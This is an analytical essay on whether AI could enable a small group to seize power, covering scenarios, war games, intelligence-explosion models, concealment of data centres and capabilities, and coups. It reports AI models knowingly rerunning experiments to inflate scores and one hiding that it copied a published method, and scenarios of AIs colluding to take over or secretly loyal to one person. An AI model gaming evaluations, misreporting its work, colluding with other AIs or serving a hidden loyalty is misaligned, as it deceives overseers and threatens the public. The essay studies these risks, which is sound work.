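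In "Plateau", no single actor could take over. FrontierAI makes a breakthrough in 2027, but rivals hire away its researchers and learn how it was done. Four months later, another company publishes a model that is about as good. By December, a group of researchers has removed the model's safeguards, and criminals are using it to attack shops, transport firms and local governments. Competition also prevents a human takeover in "Take-off", but in one of its endings, AIs from different developers secretly negotiate and jointly build a successor that takes over from humanity.

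The Centre for Future Generations says its team chose the scenarios by starting with nine yes-or-no factors, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead, which allow 512 combinations. The team discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. For instance, it left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, although it considered them plausible. It gave no probabilities for the remaining combinations. The scenarios are not independent of those in the previous section, since Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson were among the experts who commented on drafts.

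### Should there be one project or several?

Aschenbrenner supports a single national project because it could protect its secrets better and because a comfortable lead would allow time for safety work. The Centre for Future Generations also notes that a developer a year ahead of everyone else could spend longer on alignment, and that governments could intervene more easily.

Forethought's note also favours a government-led project, even though it considers a government harder to stop than a company. It argues that company boards were not designed to control political power. A chief executive might outwit the board, conspire with it or ignore it, and even a board that kept control would answer to a small group of shareholders. If a private company came close to AGI, its government would probably step in anyway, hastily and without allies. The note describes these as weakly held conclusions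 about one possible future, which other considerations might outweigh.

The note proposes that several democracies run the project jointly, so that if one became authoritarian the others could resist. It uses a rough calculation to explain why the project need not include every country. Going from one ruler to an electorate of 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from several hundred million people to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

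Members would have fixed shares of the vote, so that no country could gain control by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, as the first agreement for the satellite organisation Intelsat did, to let members negotiate a better one. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty. Without these, they would have more reason to steal the AI or bomb the data centres.

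In 2024, Hadshar and Davidson argued against merging the West's AGI projects. They thought a merger would concentrate too much power, because competing companies can check one another and give customers and governments alternatives. They were also unsure that it would bring the promised benefits. A single project might be easier to guard, but it would be a more attractive target, and China might respond by speeding up its own efforts.

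Both sides fear a project that nobody can check, so they disagree less than it first appears. An international project would meet the objection only if its members had more power than a vote on its board. A partner could resist an American president who ignored the agreement if it had its own copy of the AI or controlled essential chips.

### Who plays the war games, and by what rules

War games put people in the position of these leaders. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 sessions, held between September 2020 and July 2024, of Intelligence Rising, a game they helped to design. Usually two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policies, which can be almost anything, and divides up its research effort before it knows what the others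 have chosen. It may keep its choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and "soft" power.

| What players did | How often |
|---|---|
| Deceived other teams | In most games |
| Raced directly as states, usually after governments took over companies or became their partners | In a large minority |
| Attacked the leading side to stop it deploying the most advanced AI | In quite a few |
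| Ended the game early through overwhelming cyber power | Infrequently |
| Delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

Typical deceptions included signing a treaty against dangerous research and then continuing the research in secret. American companies hid their actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies did. When the American government tried to take control, it usually formed a partnership in which the companies decided on deployment and the state protected them by force.

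Single winners were uncommon, because several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the last turn. Theft helped the followers catch up, and so did a rule that let the facilitator announce that somebody else had independently made the same breakthrough. Players also resisted the idea that one company could get rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that their resistance may be realism or a failure of imagination, and point to the power of the East India Company in the 18th century.

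None of the twelve recurring patterns they list involves a leader who turns the AI against his or her own country. This is weak evidence that such a coup is unlikely, because one team plays the whole American government, which leaves no judge, general or opposition leader for a president to overcome. Congress and the courts matter mainly as extra dice rolls when the team attempts something like nationalisation, and another roll decides the presidential election every two turns. A player would have little to gain from a coup, and no player would have the job of resisting it.

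The AI Futures Project runs games that begin about nine months before superintelligence. One player represents the AIs, which may or may not be aligned. In one game, a cautious American president led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the cautious power but had too little compute and influence to impose a pause, and the AIs won easily. During a power struggle inside an American company in that game, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. The organisers decided in advance which leaders would be cautious, so the games illustrate what might follow from a leader's character but aren't evidence of what real leaders are like.

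In exercises by the research organisation RAND, participants play senior American officials who face an AI crisis and must recommend a response to the President. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one such exercise, the "Robot Insurgency". The format can reveal what advisers might overlook in an emergency, but it is badly suited to studying an emergency that the president causes.

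### Why the games are weak evidence about real leaders

The people who play Intelligence Rising are not much like heads of government. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who was an AI expert or training to work in the field, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI. Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, yet some had to decide what the Chinese leadership would do. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. This matters because who holds power in Washington tends to be one of the biggest variables, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

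Players also risk less than real leaders do. A player who deploys an unsafe AI loses only a four- or five-hour game, and one who tries to become a dictator does not risk prison. This probably makes players bolder, though real leaders also have more to gain.

The three facilitators designed and ran the game, then summarised it partly from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, to challenge players' assumptions, though events later turned out closer to the game than they had thought. No team ever delayed deployment, which would suggest that leaders do so less than about 7% of the time if the sessions were a random sample of real crises. But all 43 sessions used much the same rules and the same few facilitators, so running more of them would not make that figure more reliable.

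## Could one project get far enough ahead without being noticed?

Teams playing Intelligence Rising seldom won alone, because followers stole the leader's work or made the same breakthrough soon afterwards. A real actor would have to prevent both, and keep other companies and governments from noticing its progress while they could still respond. Staying ahead conflicts somewhat with secrecy, because faster research takes more computers, which are hard to hide in large numbers.

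### When AI research speeds itself up

Researchers often study an intelligence explosion with a growth model borrowed from economics. The model describes how research improves software efficiency, which is the amount of useful work AI does with a given amount of compute. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. The number r takes the place of Bostrom's recalcitrance, and people can at least try to estimate it from past progress.

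Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. If S is software efficiency and E is the total effort so far, then, in suitable units:

S = E^r and dE/dt = S

The second equation expresses the feedback, in which software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research per day. But ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Since the work goes twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Progress therefore speeds up on its own if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

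The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes three months. Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings | Next five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 93 months | 248 years |
| 1 | The same | 15 months | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 12 months | 7 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 8 months | 6 weeks |

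With r at 0.5, efficiency rises by the same amount every month, which is Bostrom's case of steady progress without an explosion. With r at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in just over ten months. Since this is impossible, something the model leaves out, such as a limit on software efficiency, must eventually stop the process.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a more detailed model for Forethought in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They guessed that once AI can do all AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone will produce more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it will produce more than ten. Even that would be far slower than Prometheus's rise in a single day. Their central estimate of r was only a little above 1, so if it was even modestly too high,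 progress could slow down instead of accelerating.

### The need for experiments

The main objection to these estimates is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. A company that suddenly had a million brilliant AI researchers would still have the same data centres, so most of the researchers might be waiting for results.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, saw internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

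Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated in three steps how much faster the research itself must be going (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps two to three times as fast.
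2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments is no more plentiful than before, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of this number, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the speed-up needed today may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that they work about twelve times faster, which is surprisingly close to the tenfold figure. On these figures, making researchers ten times faster has only doubled the company's progress.

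Cotra thinks algorithms would have to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress, which implies that growing compute normally supplies between a third and a half of that progress. By the same reasoning, making overall progress ten times as fast would require algorithms to improve about 15 to 19 times as fast and researchers to work some 210 to 360 times as fast, even before new ideas get harder to find.

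With equal weights, an explosion also requires r to be above 2 rather than 1 if better software speeds up the researchers but not the experiments. But better algorithms may also let a company run the same experiment on fewer chips, which would lower the threshold again. Cotra expects the acceleration to compound, and points out that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period.

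Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, argue that the data and assumptions on both sides are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. The dispute matters for secrecy because a small hidden cluster of chips might be enough to start an intelligence explosion if clever researchers were all that counted. If running experiments counts for as much, the actor needs data centres as large as those of the biggest companies, and must either hide them or have a respectable reason to own them.

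### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose one project is six months ahead of its only rival when its AI takes over the research, and that it then advances ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader's lead has grown from six months to five years of progress at the old pace.

The gap in calendar time has not changed. If the rival also speeds up tenfold, it will cover those five years of progress in another six months, but by then the leader will have made another five years of progress. The advantage grows because each month of the lead contains more progress, as in Bostrom's example of two projects. At the doubled pace that METR measured, a six-month lead would equal only a year of progress.

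The rival would probably speed up before it reached the starting point, whereas the example assumes that it keeps to its old pace until then. If it were already advancing five times as fast, it would cover the missing six months' worth of progress in about five weeks. In that time, the leader would gain only one year of progress instead of five years. Theft would shorten the gap further, as it does in *AI 2027*.

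The size of the initial lead also matters. An eight-day lead multiplied by ten is still less than three months of progress. A company so narrowly ahead could not count on disabling its rival before the rival had a superintelligence too.

### How close the leading companies are

Public test results give little reason to think that one project could get far ahead. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and lists the models that have held the record. OpenAI's GPT-4 held it for nearly a year from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. Over the next seven months, the record passed to OpenAI, back to Anthropic and then to Google.

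Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November, OpenAI had roughly closed that gap with its new GPT-6.2 Astra, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The record had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain would normally take about four months. OpenAI can't have done all that work in eight days, so it must have had a comparable model nearly ready before Anthropic released its own. At that point the public could see neither model.

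Models with similar scores on the index may also differ in ability. Epoch AI grades models by hand on tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 65%. In November, Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on such tasks, although the two were roughly tied on the index. Neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

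Record scores may also be rising faster. The Aggregate Digest (2026) put the best score in July at 161.6, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A rise to 174 by November is a gain of about 12 points in four months, more than two and a half times the earlier pace. This compares only two models, and the index can be off by several points for each, but it agrees with METR's finding. However, if all the leading companies are speeding up together, none of them gains a lead. When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration was 1.4 times rather than 1.9. That might mean Anthropic is pulling ahead, but METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, or that its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

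### Can AI do the research alone?

Epoch AI has also tested whether AI can make a discovery in its own field without human help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a better way to train AI after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published that method too recently for either model to have seen it.

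On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it also made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for this. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeatedly run nearly identical tests and reported lucky results, and their notes show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

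Newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data, but they could not match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method, but did not mention this in its report. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and gave up after disappointing experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as thinking of one.

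Two other evaluations support the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two case studies in which AI agents worked on questions that human researchers had already investigated in work not yet published. The agents did all the programming, but the researchers rejected the results of both projects. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported a new test of 25 machine learning challenges. Five models had twelve hours and powerful chips to design their own experiments, and all fell short of the target.

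These results are consistent with METR's, because AI can evidently make a research staff much faster before it can replace them. METR measured a company in which people choose the problems and AI does a growing share of the work, while the other tests had AI work without people. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to more complicated work.

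An actor could therefore gain a lead before Bostrom's crossover, but would need help from people who knew about the project. An actor who dismissed those people too early would have to rely on AI models that exaggerate their research findings. However, all of these tests used released models, and a stronger unreleased one might do better.

### Power, chips, buildings and staff

A project that starts from nothing would find it hard to hide its computers. Suppose it needs 100,000 advanced AI chips, and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The site then uses 140 megawatts day and night, about as much as 115,000 American homes. That power has to come from a large grid connection or a dedicated power station, and employees of the electricity company will know where it goes.

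Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, so the site needs rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph and infrared cameras can detect. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity worried about air pollution, used a heat-sensing camera on an aircraft to examine a data centre in Memphis belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. The images showed more than 30 gas turbines running, although xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. The charity had no access to secret intelligence.

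Buying the chips could also expose the project. At $30,000 each, they would cost $3 billion, and very few firms could supply them. Tegmark's Omegas avoid notice by buying ordinary hardware through shell companies, but in 2026 Nvidia has most of the market and would notice an unknown customer of this size. Epoch AI keeps public databases of AI chip sales and large data centres, so outsiders can also compare the number of chips sold with the sites known to house them.

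An actor could divide the chips among ten sites of 14 megawatts each, which would look much more like ordinary factories or commercial data centres, though each site would need its own builders, guards and technicians. Splitting a single large training run across sites is awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Thousands of separate experiments, or many copies of a finished model, are easier to spread out, so a project that had already trained its AI could hide better than one that had not.

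Staff can give a project away even if they say nothing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be building a bomb. The silence of Chinese researchers in the "Arms race" scenario is the same kind of clue. Such silence would be weaker evidence today, because the leading AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

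Secret nuclear plants are perhaps the nearest precedent for hidden data centres. An opposition group revealed Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments announced in 2009 that they had found another inside a mountain at Fordow. Both were still under construction, which suggests that large secret sites tend to be discovered before they are ready, but the record contains only the sites that somebody found. Data centres also have many more uses than enrichment plants, so an inspector who finds one still has to work out what its computers are doing.

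A well-known AI company has much less to hide. People already expect it to buy chips and build data centres, and a data centre where AI answers customers' questions looks much like one where AI designs its own successor, at least from the outside. If the company owns a million chips, a secret project could use 50,000 of them and take up only 5% of the total. The people most likely to notice are colleagues whose own experiments have to wait. The relative ease of hiding a project this way is one reason the conspirators in recent scenarios already run a leading company or a government project.

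### Unreleased models and withheld evidence

An actor that discovers how to get ten times as much from its chips gains as much computing capacity as it would from building nine more data centres, but without using more electricity or putting up buildings that satellites can see. It has to keep the discovery from rivals, but any AI company would do the same, so the secrecy would not look unusual.

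The simplest way to conceal a lead is to finish a model and not release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and further work. The delay had no sinister purpose, but while it lasted, the best publicly known AI was well behind the best in existence. Seven months is longer than the lead in the worked example. If AI progress were ten times faster than normal, a delay of that length would conceal almost six years' worth of progress at the normal pace.

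Companies also offer different versions of the same model to different people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as a single underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but only approved organisations can use Mythos. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, and the company announces it openly, but it means that ordinary users cannot find out for themselves everything the model can do.

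People have already misjudged the pace of AI progress because some models were unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. That reading no longer holds once METR's data on internal models are included. Even well-informed people were surprised, including some at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

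Anthropic gave METR access to its evidence and decided what METR could publish. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove what it called "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions and say that they depended on redacted material, but readers cannot check the reasoning behind them. The redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge how soon an intelligence explosion might come.

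There is no sign that Anthropic is hiding a plot, and it volunteered far more information than it had to. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it acknowledged that it may soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already crossed. But an actor with worse motives could give the same reason for withholding the same evidence, and outsiders could not tell the difference. Such an actor could also refuse to give METR access, and would then have to reveal only what disclosure laws require.

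Even limited access helps. In May, after reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case about the risks of automated research. But such reviewers check whether a company's claims are sound, and they would have much more trouble finding a model the company had never mentioned.

### How much compute goes into a single task

A company can also release a model and still conceal what it can do. James Tillman explains why in his Forethought essay *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (November 2026). Most recent models do better with more compute per task, for instance because they can reason longer or work in larger teams. Tillman asks what happens when a model gets more compute for one task than it ever got for one in training.

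A model might never write more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning on any problem during training. Going beyond that limit probably made little difference for the earliest reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1. Other models keep improving at a million tokens, or perhaps a billion. Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation". He sets the limit at the task size below which 99% of the training compute was spent, so that a few unusual cases don't distort the comparison, and asks how far past that limit performance keeps rising, and how steeply.

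AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, is an early example. It had about 0.4 seconds to think about each move during training. In a tournament it had about a minute, well over a hundred times as long, and it could use the extra time to play better. Tillman estimates that training it to the same standard without this ability would have cost 10 to 50 times as much.

Experiments with language models show how the ability can arise. In one he describes, researchers trained a small model on competition mathematics in two ways. The first version reasoned in one unbroken stretch of up to 24,000 tokens, and its score levelled off at about 30% when it was allowed more tokens. The second version reasoned in shorter chunks, keeping only the last part of each before starting the next. Its training limit was about the same, but its score was still rising at 128,000 tokens, where it reached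 about 35%. Another team trained a model on up to 16,000 tokens, and it kept improving when allowed up to half a million tokens.

Tillman suspects that the leading companies achieved something similar around the end of 2025, at least for some kinds of work. One piece of evidence is how many more tokens a model needs to improve as much as people do when they have ten times as long to think. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 370 times as many, while its successor, Opus 4.6, needed about 46 times as many. The margins of error are large, and Tillman calls his evidence circumstantial. METR found that a similar technique did not enable one OpenAI model to handle longer tasks. The ability probably works best in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can check its progress.

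Outsiders can't measure this properly, because companies don't publish how much compute their models had for each task in training, and outsiders can't see how much a company uses on its own tasks. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says companies use something like 10,000 times more compute with their models than the public does. This is a loose remark rather than a measurement, but it shows how large the difference might be.

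Tillman does not discuss seizures of power, but his argument about safety tests and competition between companies applies well to them. An actor would not need to hide a more advanced model if it could give its ordinary one vastly more compute for a few important tasks, such as finding a better algorithm or breaking into a rival's network. A large company could easily afford to spend $10 million on one such task, and the spending would hardly show in its electricity bill. Spending that much on every task in a training run would be ruinous, so this strategy depends on compute extrapolation.

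Safety tests are limited too, because if extra compute keeps helping, a test can show only that a model lacks a dangerous ability up to a certain budget. Testers who can afford $10,000 per task learn little about what the owner could do with a thousand times as much, unless they can predict it from how the model improves on smaller tasks. Tillman suggests asking companies to report the largest tasks in their training, and paying for a few tests at $100,000 or even $1 million each on the research that matters most for self-improvement.

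## Could AI replace the people a seizure of power needs?

An actor with a secret lead in AI still has to turn that lead into control of a country. Seizing power has always required help from other people, who can refuse. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was resisting their coup. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

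Davidson and colleagues argue that dependence on other people restrains even dictators. Dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, so they never hold power entirely alone. Sufficiently advanced AI could do all of this work, and a seizure of power would then need the approval of only the few people who planned it. Davidson and colleagues consider this danger comparable in importance to an AI takeover and much more neglected.

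### How a minority takes over an army

Davidson explained how coups work without AI in an interview for AXRP's *46* (2025). In a military coup, officers use their troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, the head of government removes the limits on their own power, for instance by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters and rewriting the law. A military coup may be over in a day, while an executive coup can take years, and people may never agree on when it happened. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

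A military coup does not need most of the army. Davidson bases this claim on the book *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore have to make everyone in the army expect the coup to succeed.

Officers' expectations about whether a coup will succeed can determine whether it does. Suppose an officer would lose four times as much by joining a coup that fails as by opposing one that succeeds. Joining is then the safer choice only if the coup has more than an 80% chance of success. But that chance depends on the other officers, who are making the same calculation. If they all expect the coup to succeed, they all join and it succeeds, even if most of them preferred the old government. The same coup would fail if they all expected it to, because nobody would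 join.

This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce, without exaggerating too much, that the generals support them. Singh also describes plotters who call the senior commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander leaves thinking the others support it. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win like this, because the rest would have no safe way to find out that they outnumbered it.

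Control of the army may still not be enough. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The soldiers needed everybody else to keep the country running.

Established democracies very rarely suffer military coups. Davidson argues that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too, so the belief that a coup would fail is self-reinforcing. A president who wanted their help with an executive coup would face the same belief. Executive coups have nevertheless been the more serious threat to democracies in recent decades, because they can get a long way before they need soldiers' help.

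### Three ways around a refusal

A workforce of AIs loyal to one leader is the risk factor that needs the least deception, as in Hadshar's scenario of a head of state who cancels an election. Davidson told AXRP that, under current law, it might be entirely legal to program military robots to obey the American commander-in-chief. A leader who used such robots to seize power would not need soldiers willing to break their oaths.

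The leader would also not have to justify each step to such a workforce, because AIs that simply follow instructions don't need to be persuaded. Leaders who want more power usually need an ideology or a plausible excuse to rally supporters, and some supporters drop out when the excuse stops being convincing. If AIs can also do most of the country's ordinary work, the leader could survive the kind of unpopularity that ended military rule in Ghana.

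A plotter who uses secretly loyal AI, as in the Reeves case, does not need to be head of state and might not need many such systems. Davidson gives the example of an automated army in which 10% of the machines are secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis, so the 10% would win. In this case, programming military AI to stand aside when it is unclear who is in charge would let whoever moves first win, even though it seems like a precaution.

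Exclusive access to powerful AI abilities can help a leader seize power even while the soldiers are human. An executive coup is a long contest that either side can lose. In 2002, opponents of Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, detained him for two days before he returned to office, and he later won re-election. In such a close contest, a leader whose AI was far better at strategy than any human adviser would have a large advantage, as long as the courts, the legislature and the opposition had nothing similar. The same AI might also be superhuman at persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

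Hacking connects this risk factor with the automation of armies. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the report's passage about an actor who disables some autonomous military systems and seizes others during a constitutional crisis, and applies the idea to Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos. Mythos is far from enough for a coup, but the restriction means a few institutions have hacking abilities that the rest lack.

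The three risk factors make different people unnecessary. A loyal AI workforce replaces subordinates who might refuse. A secret loyalty bypasses the institutions that are supposed to be in command. Exclusive access to AI lets the actor defeat opponents without replacing subordinates. As the Reeves case illustrates, one risk factor can lead to another, so a country that guards against only one may not be much safer.

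### Watching officials instead of replacing them

Rulers may get some of the benefit long before AI can replace anybody. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) summarises an essay that he and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote for *Foreign Affairs*. They start from an old problem of autocracy, which scholars call the loyalty-competence trade-off. A talented general wins wars but is also well placed to stage a coup, so dictators tend to promote loyal mediocrities and then govern badly.

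Gunitsky and Schneier think AI could, in principle, give dictators two ways to have a competent state without the risk of betrayal. They could monitor their subordinates closely enough to deter disloyalty, or replace them with machines.

China has tried monitoring its officials with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky suspects that the system worked too well. Local governments could not tolerate that much scrutiny, and in 2019 they began to roll it back under pressure from the officials it monitored.

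The officials could resist because the state could not dismiss thousands of experienced people and still collect taxes and run hospitals as before. If AI had been able to do their jobs, they would have had much less bargaining power. Zero Trust is therefore good evidence that officials can defeat monitoring, but weak evidence about what happens once a ruler can also replace them.

Maria Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, points out that officials have long protected democracies by stalling, leaking or refusing to cooperate, and warns that AI surveillance would help autocrats find those who do. Officials who expect software to detect a delayed file or an unusual phone call may comply, which would give the ruler an obedient civil service without automating it.

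Monitoring has a statistical weakness, however. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) explains that any system for predicting disloyalty needs a threshold for raising the alarm. A low threshold accuses innocent people, who may turn against the regime, and a high one misses real threats. Suppose a government watches ten million people, of whom 1,000 are plotting against it, and its software correctly classifies 99% of both groups. It flags 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one suspect in a hundred is guilty. The article finds that China swings between tightening its controls and suddenly loosening them.

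Even when an alarm correctly identifies whom to arrest, somebody still has to make the arrest, and a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey, as Jie Lian stresses in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026). Software can probably take over a ministry's paperwork some years before robots can hold a city. In the meantime, a leader could automate most of the government and still need human soldiers in a crisis, as the Soviet plotters did.

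### King Murdas and the digital praetorians

Gunitsky opens with a robot fable that the Polish writer Stanisław Lem published in 1964. King Murdas is so afraid of betrayal that he has his ministers, his court and his family killed. When this does not calm him, he has himself mechanically extended throughout his capital, until he and the kingdom are one machine and nobody is left to betray him. Then he falls asleep, and his dreams begin to plot against him.

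Some governments openly hope to replace people with AI. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters do not exist and will never be arrested. Nor will they protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she ran onto a live news programme with an anti-war sign soon after the invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. These are announcements, and ministers have an obvious reason to make them sound impressive.

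Gunitsky and Schneier object that AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and that the ruler cannot judge whether the engineers are doing this honestly. A dictator who wanted to stop depending on unreliable people would end up depending on a much smaller group whose work is harder to understand. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Rome's emperors but had auctioned off the empire by the end of the second century.

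The engineers' power comes from controlling what the ruler sees. They decide which threats the system flags and how it presents them, and they can adjust the software that selects whom to arrest. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Putin relied on his security services for information. A future ruler may rely on messages and camera feeds that the system has sorted. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could then help him without attacking anyone, by delaying the alerts a few hours. Gunitsky compares this with the end of Nero, whose guard abandoned him for a rival.

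Russia already treats IT specialists as hard to replace. When they began to leave in 2022, the government offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their companies from taxes. Seven months into the war, it also spared them from mobilisation. Only a few engineers may be essential, but a regime cannot know in advance which ones, so it has to keep all of them content.

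Most autocracies would also have to rent the AI from abroad. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will run the large data centre that the Emirates are building with OpenAI, and they will do so under American law. Washington showed that it can cut off access in June 2026, when an export-control order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models and the company withdrew them from everyone until the government lifted the order. Rulers have long used foreign guards to protect against coups, as Gunitsky notes, because such guards have no local faction to join, but a ruler whose police force runs on rented AI could lose it overnight.

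### Is a small group easier to control?

Automation may still reduce a ruler's risk of betrayal even though, as the objection shows, it does not eliminate it. Suppose each person who could betray the ruler has a 1% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. Cutting the number of such people from 1,000 to ten would lower the chance of at least one betrayal within the year from nearly 100% to about 10%. With only ten, the ruler can also pay them extravagantly, guard their families and watch them around the clock.

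Each of the ten, however, can do far more damage than one member of a thousand-soldier force. They probably know one another, so their decisions would not be independent. The ruler would have trouble using AI to watch them, because they maintain that AI. A second team with its own system could check the first, but that would double the number of people able to turn on the ruler, and the two teams might collude.

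A more basic limit of the objection is that it concerns the ruler's safety, and a country can lose its freedom to an insecure ruler as easily as to a secure one. After members of the Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Caligula in AD 41, senators talked of restoring the Republic, but the guard proclaimed Claudius emperor instead. Engineers who betray a dictator may likewise install another one or take power themselves. In Forethought's terms, they would be plotters with their own secret loyalty. Gunitsky and Schneier disagree with Forethought about how safe an automated ruler would be, but both sides expect power to move to whoever controls the AI.

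The objection therefore applies most strongly to a dictator who buys AI without understanding it, and less to the head of a frontier company, who already employs the engineers and may understand much of their work.

### If AI also maintains itself

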